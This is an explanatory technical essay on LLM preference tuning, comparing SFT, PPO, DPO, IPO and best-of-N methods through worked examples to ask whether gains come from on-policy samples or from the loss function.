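# Do preference-tuning gains come from the model's own samples or from the loss function?

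## What changes when a model moves from supervised to preference tuning

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a large language model. The developer starts with a model that can already write fluent text, collects judgments about which of several responses to a prompt is better, and trains the model to write more responses like the better ones. This usually follows a simpler stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce examples of good responses. Models that go through both stages often do better than models that stop after SFT, and researchers disagree about why.

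Many preference methods train on responses the model has just written, so the gain might come from training on these samples. Preference methods also use a different loss function (the formula that training minimises). Most of these losses make bad responses less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only makes good responses more likely, so the gain might come from the loss instead. A typical pipeline changes both at once, so comparing the finished models cannot separate their effects.

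### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response $y$ to the prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Researchers borrow a word from reinforcement learning and call this distribution over responses a *policy*. SFT takes steps of the form

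$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $D_{\text{SFT}}$ is the set of example responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over that set. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. Every response in the set gets the same weight, and the formula does not represent whether one answer is worse than another.

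*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example of the full sequence, which turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, some of whom wrote example answers, and ran SFT over those answers 16 times. The SFT model usually becomes the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference tuning starts from it and is designed to stay close to it.

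### Preference pairs and reward models

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. A *preference pair* records such a judgment as a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, from 1952, which gives each response a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

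A *reward model* is a network that learns these scores by minimising $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Once the reward model exists it can score responses that no person has ever read, although it becomes unreliable on text very unlike its training data. For that reason the usual goal has two terms:

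$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned policy has moved from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

### REINFORCE and PPO

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992, is the plainest way to pursue this goal. The training run draws a response from the policy as it now stands, scores it, and moves the weights in proportion to the score:

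$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\bar r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\bar r$ is the reward minus the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. The reward includes the KL penalty, if there is one. The SFT step takes $y$ from a dataset, whereas this step samples $y$ from $\pi_\theta$ and multiplies the gradient by $\bar r$, which can be negative.

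Suppose the policy writes four answers and the reward model scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8. REINFORCE compares each score with the average, 5, so it raises the probability of the answers that scored 6 and 8 and lowers the probability of the other two. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, call this downward push a *negative gradient*. Raising the probability of one response always lowers the probability of some others, because probabilities sum to one, but the term applies only when a method picks out particular responses and multiplies their gradient by a negative number.

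Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train InstructGPT, extends this method. Another network, the value model, predicts the reward from a partial response, and each token gets credit or blame for how much it changed that prediction. PPO also takes several steps on each batch of samples. The first step changes the policy, so PPO then computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. If the ratio has moved outside a narrow range around 1 in the direction the update was pushing, the token stops contributing to the update.

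A PPO run must hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and the value model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). GRPO, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1 in 2025, drops the value model and compares each response with a group of others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Developers mostly use GRPO where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, so they don't need a reward model either.

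### DPO and IPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the two-term goal above. The policy that best meets it has a known form, which they rearranged to express the reward through the policy: $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a classification loss on preference pairs in which the policy's own log-probabilities play the part of the reward. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for that implicit reward, and the update is

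$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight on each pair's gradient is large when the policy still ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks toward zero as the policy learns to rank it correctly.

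It shrinks but never reaches zero, and Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, saw a danger there. If people always prefer one response to another, Bradley–Terry can fit that fact only with an infinite gap in score, and then no value of $\beta$ holds the policy near its reference. Real datasets often contain one label per pair, so every preference looks certain. Their alternative, IPO, sets a finite target. With $h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$, the loss is $(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ and the update is

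$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+2\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\big(\tfrac{1}{2\tau}-h_\theta\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

IPO stops widening the gap when it reaches $\frac{1}{2\tau}$ and narrows it if it overshoots. The gap is measured relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings (2024)* proves that a policy can therefore reach zero IPO loss on a pair and still give the rejected response the higher probability, if the reference policy favoured that response by more than that margin.

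### Best-of-N and its relatives

Some methods keep the SFT loss and change only the text that goes into it. Best-of-N fine-tuning draws $N$ responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and minimises $-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)$. With the four answers above, it would train only on the one that scored 8. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps them all and weights each by the exponential of its reward, so it still trains on the worst answer, with a small weight. ReST and RAFT, both from 2023, repeat a cycle of sampling from the current policy, filtering by reward and running SFT on the remaining responses.

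Wang and colleagues show that all of these methods fit one expression, an average of $C\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over some source of text $D$. The coefficient $C$ is 1 for SFT, 1 or 0 for filtered SFT, and the reward for REINFORCE. For DPO it is positive on the chosen response and negative on the rejected one. The dispute is then whether the gains come from $D$ or from $C$. The survey gives filtered SFT on correct answers as an example of changing $D$ alone. Its offline and online versions have the same formula, except that the SFT model writes the responses offline and the current policy writes them online.

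### On-policy is a matter of degree

An *offline* method trains on a fixed set of responses. An *online* method draws new responses from the policy during training. *On-policy sampling* means that the training text comes from the current policy or a very recent version of it, though how recent is open to argument. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods by who produced the text and counts replayed responses from earlier versions of the policy as off-policy. Wang and colleagues count responses from the previous step's policy as on-policy, which is more or less necessary for PPO to qualify.

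Tajwar and colleagues control how out of date the responses are with two settings in their training loop. $B$ is the number of responses the run draws before it starts updating, and $T$ is the number of passes it makes over them. If a run draws 256 responses and uses 64 per update, the policy has already been updated three times when it trains on the last 64. Drawing 64 at a time removes that lag. Raising $T$ also makes the responses more out of date, but because it reuses them, it can cause overfitting to particular samples in a way that raising $B$ does not. REINFORCE uses each response once. PPO, ReST and online RWR reuse theirs, and of these only PPO has the ratio check against stale tokens.

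A DPO run on a fixed dataset is at the far end of the same scale, with one round of sampling before training starts and $B$ equal to the whole dataset.

### Four changes at once

The comparison that made preference tuning famous is between an SFT model and a PPO model that started from it. InstructGPT shows how much differs between the two models.

Moving from supervised to preference tuning changes both where the responses come from and how they are judged. In the SFT stage, Ouyang and colleagues used responses written by contractors and treated each one as good because a person had written it. In the PPO stage, the policy generated the responses and a 6-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The reward model also influenced the SFT stage, however, because they picked the final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

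Then there is the downward push, which SFT lacks and which PPO gets from below-average rewards.

The stages also used different numbers of prompts, with about 13,000 for SFT training, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 for PPO. The PPO prompts needed no human labels. OpenAI's API customers supplied all of them, whereas labelers wrote some of the SFT prompts. During PPO, the model can generate a new answer each time it returns to a prompt, so the amount of training text depends on computing power, while SFT can only reuse the answers labelers wrote. PPO also starts from the trained SFT model.

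The reward model learns from a fixed set of human comparisons, and its scores for new responses all derive from them, so generating more text adds no human judgment. Tajwar and colleagues therefore describe on-policy preference tuning as a kind of offline reinforcement learning with a learned reward. If fresh samples help, they do so by making better use of the same human labels.

### A grid of text source and loss

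The same paper sorts methods by whether they sample from the current policy, whether they reuse those samples, and whether they have a negative gradient. The grid below omits reuse and splits offline text by who wrote it, because this affects how to interpret "offline" results.

| Who wrote the training responses | Loss only raises likelihoods | Loss also lowers some likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| People or other models, fixed set | SFT on demonstrations; SFT on the chosen responses of borrowed pairs | DPO and IPO on borrowed pairs |
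| The reference policy, fixed set | SFT on the chosen responses of its own pairs; offline best-of-N | DPO and IPO in their original recipe |
| The current policy, redrawn during training | ReST, RAFT, online RWR, online best-of-N | REINFORCE, PPO; DPO and IPO with fresh pairs |

InstructGPT's two models sit in opposite corners, top left and bottom right, so comparing them changes both the row and the column. A useful experiment changes only one of these. Comparing SFT on the chosen responses with DPO on the same pairs changes only the column. Both methods train on the same chosen responses, but DPO also uses the rejected ones and trains the model against them. Comparing DPO on fixed pairs with DPO on fresh pairs changes only the row.

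The grid puts PPO and DPO in the same column, but they weight responses differently. PPO weights single responses by a separate reward model's scores, while DPO weights pairs by its own implicit reward and gives little weight to pairs it has already learned. Moving from DPO to PPO therefore changes the form of the loss as well as how recently the text was generated.

### Two questions in place of one

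Standard DPO draws no samples during training, so if it beats SFT, fresh samples cannot be the reason. Its advantage must come from the rejected responses, the loss, the amount of data, or the kind of text in the pairs. If PPO beats DPO, lowering the probability of bad responses is a poor explanation because both methods do that. PPO adds samples from the current model and scores for far more responses than people labelled. A single-cause explanation of why preference tuning beats SFT probably covers only one of these steps, either SFT to DPO or DPO to PPO.

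Offline preference tuning can also start with on-policy data. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses in each pair from the reference policy and then start training from that same policy, so at the first step the pairs are samples from the model being trained. Because $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at that step, the implicit reward is zero for every response and every pair gets the same weight, $\sigma(0)=\frac12$. The samples go out of date only as the policy changes. So when DPO on such pairs beats SFT on human demonstrations, part of the gain could still come from training on the model's own samples. When PPO beats DPO on such pairs, the result bears on the value of refreshing the samples but leaves open how much the model's original samples contributed.

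Many developers use public preference pairs written by other models, so the training data is off-policy from the start. For this case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the chosen responses to bring the reference policy closer to the models that wrote the data. This narrows the mismatch for the chosen responses, but the rejected ones may still be text the model would almost never produce. Part of DPO training then goes to lowering probabilities that were already close to zero.

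## What theory predicts about samples and losses

Several preference methods have the same best policy, so most of the dispute about samples and losses would disappear with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Theory is useful here mainly for showing which of these conditions, when it doesn't hold, makes the methods produce different policies.

### One optimum for several losses

Take a single prompt and the usual goal, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Now define a policy by multiplying each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$:

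$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log Z+\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and putting this back into the goal turns it into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

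The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. PPO and REINFORCE with a KL penalty move $\pi$ toward it.

DPO reaches $\pi^*$ differently. Its loss is lowest when the implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, gives the true probability that people prefer one response to the other in every pair. Under Bradley–Terry, the implicit reward must then equal the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, and the policy with that implicit reward is $\pi^*$. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) also reaches $\pi^*$ if it samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and weights each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, because the distribution that best fits the weighted responses is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$.

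So if the data covered every response and the optimiser were exact, the choice among PPO, DPO and RWR would affect only how much computation training takes. Tajwar and colleagues make the same point and add that real training has neither full coverage nor infinite computation. Even in the ideal case, the equivalence does not hold for Best-of-N, whose optimum depends on $N$, or for IPO, which fits win rates instead of rewards.

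### Three responses worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy samples them with probabilities 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, so it rarely produces A, the best one.

In best-of-N fine-tuning with $N=2$ (Bo2), A wins whenever it appears in a pair, so its share of the training text is $1-0.95^2=0.0975$. A model that fits this text perfectly gives A a probability of 0.0975, and further passes over the same batch don't change it. If each round instead draws new pairs from the updated model and the model fits the winners perfectly, A's probability after $k$ rounds is $1-0.95^{2^k}$.

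| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.050 | 0.550 | 0.400 |
| Bo2 on one batch, any number of passes | 0.098 | 0.743 | 0.160 |
| Bo2, two rounds of fresh samples | 0.185 | 0.789 | 0.026 |
| Bo2, five rounds | 0.806 | 0.194 | 0.000 |
| Bo2, six rounds | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| Shared optimum $\pi^*$ at $\beta=0.1$ | 0.931 | 0.069 | 0.000 |

All the Bo2 rows use the same loss, so the increase from 0.098 to 0.806 comes entirely from resampling. B's share grows the most at first, because B is common and usually beats C, and A overtakes it only in the fourth round. By round six, A's share exceeds its share in $\pi^*$. Bo2 has no KL penalty, so further rounds push A's share toward 1.

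Given unlimited pairs from the reference policy, DPO can produce the gain through its loss alone. At $\beta=0.1$ the unnormalised weights are $0.05\,e^{10}\approx 1101$ for A, $0.55\,e^{5}\approx 82$ for B and 0.40 for C, so a single optimisation raises the probability of A from 0.05 to 0.93 without new samples. With only ten pairs, however, all twenty draws miss A with probability $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio between B and C, so a policy that almost never answers A can have the same loss as one that answers A 99% of the time.

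Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any other policy with the same probability ratios among the responses in the data, whatever probabilities it gives to other responses. In their analysis, a gradient step doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Real networks share weights across responses, so training can change the probabilities of those responses too, and Kim and colleagues observed a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also gaining probability. The effect on A would then depend on how the network generalises.

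Bo2 does worse when the sampled pairs happen to miss A. If ten pairs contain no A and the model fits the ten winners exactly, A's probability drops to zero and no later round can draw it again. Small training steps make this less severe, but resampling can only amplify a response that the policy still produces. A single pair containing A also gives DPO only weak evidence that A is better, because the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards predicts that people prefer A to C only 73% of the time and A to B only 62%.

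### Coverage

Reinforcement learning theorists have a general name for the trouble with A. *Coverage* measures how well the training text includes what a good policy would write, and one common version is the largest ratio between the two probabilities:

$$C=\max_{x,y}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A policy that always answers A has a ratio of $1/0.05=20$.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to distinguish offline DPO from online RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a reward model and then optimizes the policy against it with an algorithm such as PPO. The paper proves that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the ratio is bounded for every possible policy, while online RLHF needs the bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference. In the example, a policy with a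 KL divergence of 0.14 or less can raise A's probability to about 0.2 at most, so the relevant ratio is about 4 instead of 20.

The gap between online RLHF and DPO comes partly from the KL penalty. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is an average over the policy's own responses, so a training run can only measure it by sampling from the policy. Online RLHF does this at every step. The derivation of DPO uses the penalty, but DPO training never measures it, and Song and colleagues prove that with partial coverage a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from the reference. Their method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds fresh, unlabelled samples used only to estimate the KL term. In their 2024 experiments, HyPO beat DPO on a summarisation task and a chat benchmark. If that result holds up, some of the value of on-policy samples comes from estimating the KL penalty rather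 than from learning which responses are good.

Their theorem is often cited as proving more than it does. The RLHF method uses a separate reward model as well as fresh samples, so the proof does not isolate the effect of sampling. They leave DPO with freshly labelled pairs to later work. They also note that the local bound can be exponentially large, though it is always finite.

### Online DPO and improving coverage

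Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse the simplest form of online DPO. Each round consists of sampling a batch of pairs from the current policy, having an annotator label them, and minimising the DPO loss on that batch against the original reference policy. Earlier theory treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model, whereas they study how it changes with the policy.

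The argument starts with a batch large enough to contain some information about the target $\pi^*$. Training on it moves the policy into a region around $\pi^*$ where every policy covers the target better than the starting policy did. The next batch is therefore more informative, the error after it is smaller, and the region shrinks again. In the three-response example, the ratio between A's target probability and its sampling probability before training is $0.93/0.05$, about 19. If the first round raises A's sampling probability to 0.5, the ratio falls below 2, and the chance that the next ten pairs miss A is about one in a million.

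Online sampling can greatly reduce the number of labelled pairs needed. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error the developer will accept and $R$ a limit on the distance between the target's parameters and the reference's. Leaving out logarithms and constants, any offline method that samples from the reference policy needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. Online DPO needs about $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger. In the worst case $C$ grows like $e^R$, so at $R=10$ the factor multiplying $1/\varepsilon^2$ is around 22,000 for offline methods and 100 for online DPO. Both still need a first batch of about $C$ pairs, because even online DPO must find the rare good response once before it can find it more often.

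The proof assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The log of each response's probability, relative to the reference, must be linear in known features, which is far simpler than a neural network. The target must lie within that class of policies and vary along every feature direction, and coverage must worsen fairly regularly with distance from the target. Each round must minimise its loss exactly. The annotator must also label every new pair according to people's true preferences. This is probably the assumption furthest from practice, where a reward model trained on the old pairs usually does the labelling.

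In the same work, Kim, Yun and colleagues also replace half of each batch with samples from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to make comparisons as informative as possible. This version converges in two rounds and no longer depends on the starting policy's coverage. In this setting, then, on-policy samples help because they improve coverage, and well-chosen fixed samples can provide much of the same benefit. Nobody can compute such a distribution for a language model, because it requires a calculation over the possible responses to every prompt. But the result suggests that offline data varies widely in quality, and that some of it is much better than samples from the reference policy.

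### Fresh responses with second-hand labels

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, examines why online methods would outperform offline ones when the labels on their new responses come from a reward model trained on the original pairs. Its first theorems show that online methods should have no advantage if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same functions and each stage of training is exact. Under these conditions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same set of solutions as fitting the policy directly to the preference data, whatever responses the data covers. If the objective also includes a reference policy and the policy class is flexible enough to contain the ideal solutions, the direct method is DPO. The two approaches are equivalent because the reward model is then a change of variables, which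 does not affect which solutions maximise the likelihood.

In the three-response example, the ten pairs without A don't constrain the reward model's score for A either. That score is arbitrary, and drawing A from the current policy a hundred times returns the same score each time. Fresh samples help here only if the reward model accurately scores responses it wasn't trained on. Song and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their two routes differ in reward modelling and in how they apply the KL penalty, whereas under the equivalence theorem the two routes are equally flexible.

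The paper then tests the prediction, and it fails. The experiment used Pythia models (small open models from 2023) on summarisation and kept the DPO loss, the starting checkpoint and the human pairs the same. The online version sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human pairs, and used the top and bottom summaries as the new pair. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. At 1.4 billion parameters, SFT won 26.2% of comparisons and offline DPO won 49.7%, or 52.2% with a second pass over the data. Online DPO won 56.1% when it started from the SFT model and 59.3% when it started from the offline DPO model. At 2.8 billion parameters, SFT won 30.5%, offline DPO 54.9%, online DPO from the SFT model 60.8%, and online DPO from the offline DPO model 59.4%.

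The same human labels improved the policy more when they were used through a reward model than when they were used directly. The loss was the same in both cases, so the extra gain must come from the data, which differed in at least two ways. The online pairs came from the model's own samples, and they matched the best of 25 with the worst, which is likely a starker contrast than in an ordinary human-labelled pair.

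The paper's explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network tends to learn simple functions from less data, so the reward model learns a fairly simple judge, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for that judge. These two stages search a smaller set of policies than DPO does. Reward models smaller than the policy picked the best of $N$ samples nearly as well as reward models of the same size, which suggests that judging is simple. The online gain also nearly vanished in two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing, which further supports the explanation. For two-word summaries, online DPO's win rate was 23.2%, against 21.9% for offline DPO. When the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a hidden human summary, online DPO scored 0.352, against 0.354 for offline DPO.

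Both tests fit other explanations too. There are few possible two-word summaries, so a fixed dataset can cover them far better, and coverage theory also predicts a small gain there. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the text of summaries it never sees, and a poor reward model would undermine online training under any theory. The paper tests five rival explanations, including an intrinsic value of online samples and easier optimisation, but acknowledges that it cannot conclusively rule them out. Its preferred hypothesis is consistent with its experiments, but no one has yet shown that it predicts results better than coverage theory where the two differ.

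### When the sampling distribution moves the target

Under Bradley–Terry, DPO has the same ideal optimum whichever distribution supplies the pairs, provided every response appears. Sampling then affects only how fast and how reliably training gets there. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop Bradley–Terry and show that sampling can change the destination. They work mainly with IPO, whose best policy they can write down:

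$$\pi^*_\mu(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(w_\mu(y)/\tau\big),\qquad w_\mu(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the responses, and $w_\mu(y)$ is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins against responses drawn from $\mu$. A response's score therefore depends on which responses it is compared with.

The sampling distribution can change which response IPO favours. Suppose people prefer D to E 60% of the time, D to F 60% of the time, and E to F 95% of the time. Bradley–Terry cannot represent these preferences, because it requires any response that beats E to beat F by more than E does. D beats both E and F head to head. But if F makes up 80% of the samples and D and E 10% each, E wins 85% of its comparisons and D only 59%, so IPO favours E. If D makes up 80% and the others 10% each, D wins 52% and E about 47%, so IPO favours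 D. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution ranks the head-to-head winner first for every set of preferences, but that some distribution does so for any particular set that has such a winner.

When preferences follow Bradley–Terry, or any other model in which the margin of preference grows with distance in the ranking, IPO ranks the responses correctly under any sampling distribution. Sampling still affects how far apart IPO places them. Shifting the sampling toward better responses widens the gaps between the good ones under a condition that holds, for example, when a few good responses compete with each other and many others lose to all of them. On-policy sampling from an improving model produces this shift, so the resulting policy discriminates better between responses and varies less.

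Chen and colleagues model tuning over many rounds, where the latest policy supplies some of the next round's responses and also replaces part of the reference policy. With large updates and mostly on-policy sampling, the policy can keep oscillating if preferences are cyclic (D over E, E over F, F over D), or collapse onto very few responses if preferences are strongly ordered. They also identify settings under which the loop converges, and find similar behaviour for DPO.

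Replacing the reference policy causes trouble even without odd preferences. Kim, Yun and colleagues point out that if each round solves its KL-penalised problem exactly and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round, the policy after $K$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(Kr/\beta)$, the same as after one round with the penalty coefficient cut to $\beta/K$. In the three-response example, a second round at $\beta=0.1$ raises the probability of A from 0.93 to 0.9995.

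When an online method with a moving reference beats its offline version, part of the gain may come from a weaker constraint to stay near the original model, which is easy to miss when reading experiments. Kim, Yun and colleagues keep the original reference throughout. The standard online DPO procedure that Kim, Bai and colleagues describe replaces it every round, and in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* the reference is whichever policy generated the data. The 59.3% win rate for online DPO on top of offline DPO may partly reflect this weaker constraint. The 56.1% win rate for online DPO from the SFT model avoids the problem because that run and offline DPO had the same starting model and reference.

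### Forward and reverse KL

Tajwar and colleagues try to explain both fresh samples and the negative gradient with one idea, the direction of the KL divergence. The KL divergence between two distributions changes when they swap places:

$$\text{forward: }\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)=\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\qquad \text{reverse: }\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

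The forward KL averages over the target's responses, so it heavily penalises a policy that rarely gives a response the target often gives. Training on it spreads probability over all the good responses (*mode-covering*). The reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. It penalises responses the target rarely gives but only lightly penalises leaving out good ones, so training on it can concentrate probability on one cluster of them (*mode-seeking*). If the target splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy gives only one of them, the forward KL is infinite and the reverse KL is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$.

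One lemma covers offline methods that raise likelihoods with non-negative weights, such as offline RWR and best-of-N. Maximising the weighted likelihood is the same as minimising the forward KL from a target distribution to the policy, where the target is the reference policy multiplied by the weights and rescaled to sum to one. These methods are therefore mode-covering. The proof is a few lines of algebra, with little to dispute.

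According to another lemma, on-policy methods, including supervised ones with no negative gradient, minimise a reverse KL and are therefore mode-seeking. For reinforcement learning, the proof is the identity at the start of this section, where the goal equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. For on-policy weighted likelihood, the proof is only an assertion that these methods optimise the same goal. Taken literally, that assertion can't be right for Bo2, which went past $\pi^*$ in the example.

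A weaker claim is true, though, and it matters more for the question of samples against losses. When responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of their log-probability is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Subtracting a constant from every weight therefore leaves the average update unchanged. In the first round of Bo2, each response's weight is its share of the training text divided by its current probability, which gives 1.95 for A, 1.35 for B and 0.40 for C. These weights average 1 under the policy, and subtracting 1 from each gives $+0.95$, $+0.35$ and $-0.60$. So Bo2, which only raises likelihoods, makes on average the same first step as a method that explicitly lowers C's probability.

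This works only while the samples are fresh. Once the policy has moved away from the text it trains on, the average gradient is no longer zero, and an explicit negative gradient has an effect that positive weights can't reproduce. A negative gradient should therefore matter most on fixed data. With fresh samples, it can only make each step less noisy, which Tajwar and colleagues conjecture but don't prove.

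Their lemma on the negative gradient is much weaker than the other two. It compares an update that raises $y_w$ and lowers $y_l$ with one that only raises $y_w$. For any model, it shows that there is *some* suitable dataset on which the first update leaves at least as large a gap between the two log-probabilities. The proof finds one rejected response that works for a given chosen response, so the result may not hold for the rejected responses in a real preference dataset. The gap can also widen when both probabilities fall, if the rejected one falls faster. A second part of the lemma does show the chosen response gaining probability, but only if the updates that raise the two responses' likelihoods do not, on average, point in similar directions. This condition may commonly fail, because two answers to the same prompt often share most of their wording. The argument also treats two training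 runs as though they kept the same weights, when they diverge after one step.

Tajwar and colleagues add a theorem that a reverse-KL step shifts probability more aggressively than a forward-KL step. It compares pairs of responses with either equal current probabilities or equal target probabilities. A and B have neither, but the update formulas can still be applied to the example. Starting from the reference policy with $\pi^*$ as the target, and up to the step size, a forward-KL (mode-covering) step changes the scores of A, B and C by $+0.88$, $-0.48$ and $-0.40$. A reverse-KL (mode-seeking) step changes them by $+0.34$, $+0.96$ and $-1.30$. The reverse-KL step gives the largest increase to B, the common and fairly good response, while the forward-KL step raises only A's score.

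The forward step needs text written by $\pi^*$, which doesn't exist yet. Samples from the reference policy can be used instead, but A then needs a weight of about 19, and a set of ten pairs has a 36% chance of containing no A. Fresh sampling is slower in theory but needs only text from the current policy.

### Why no effect sizes come out of this

None of these results predicts how many points of win rate fresh samples would add. Nobody can compute the coverage ratio for a language model, because it is a maximum over every possible response. The offline bound of Kim, Yun and colleagues describes the hardest case for an offline learner. Their online guarantee contains a factor of 52, another factor that grows with the number of features, and an exponential in the size of the rewards, so no developer could use it to choose a batch size.

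The benefit of resampling depends on how often the model already writes its best answer. If the reference policy in the example gave A a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.05, a single Bo2 round would raise it to 0.51, and ten pairs would almost always include it, so fixed data would be nearly good enough. If A started at 0.001, ten pairs would miss it 98% of the time, and five rounds of resampling would raise it only to 0.03. Resampling has a large effect with a practical amount of compute somewhere between these cases, so theory predicts that fresh samples help most when good responses are uncommon but not extremely rare.

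The calculations so far have also used the true reward. Suppose the reward model mistakenly ranks C above A and B. One round of Bo2 raises C's probability from 0.40 to 0.64, two rounds raise it to 0.87, and after five rounds the policy produces almost nothing else. Resampling amplifies whatever the reward model ranks highest. These theorems either assume correct labels or leave the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text unmeasured.

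## Small experiments with a known reward

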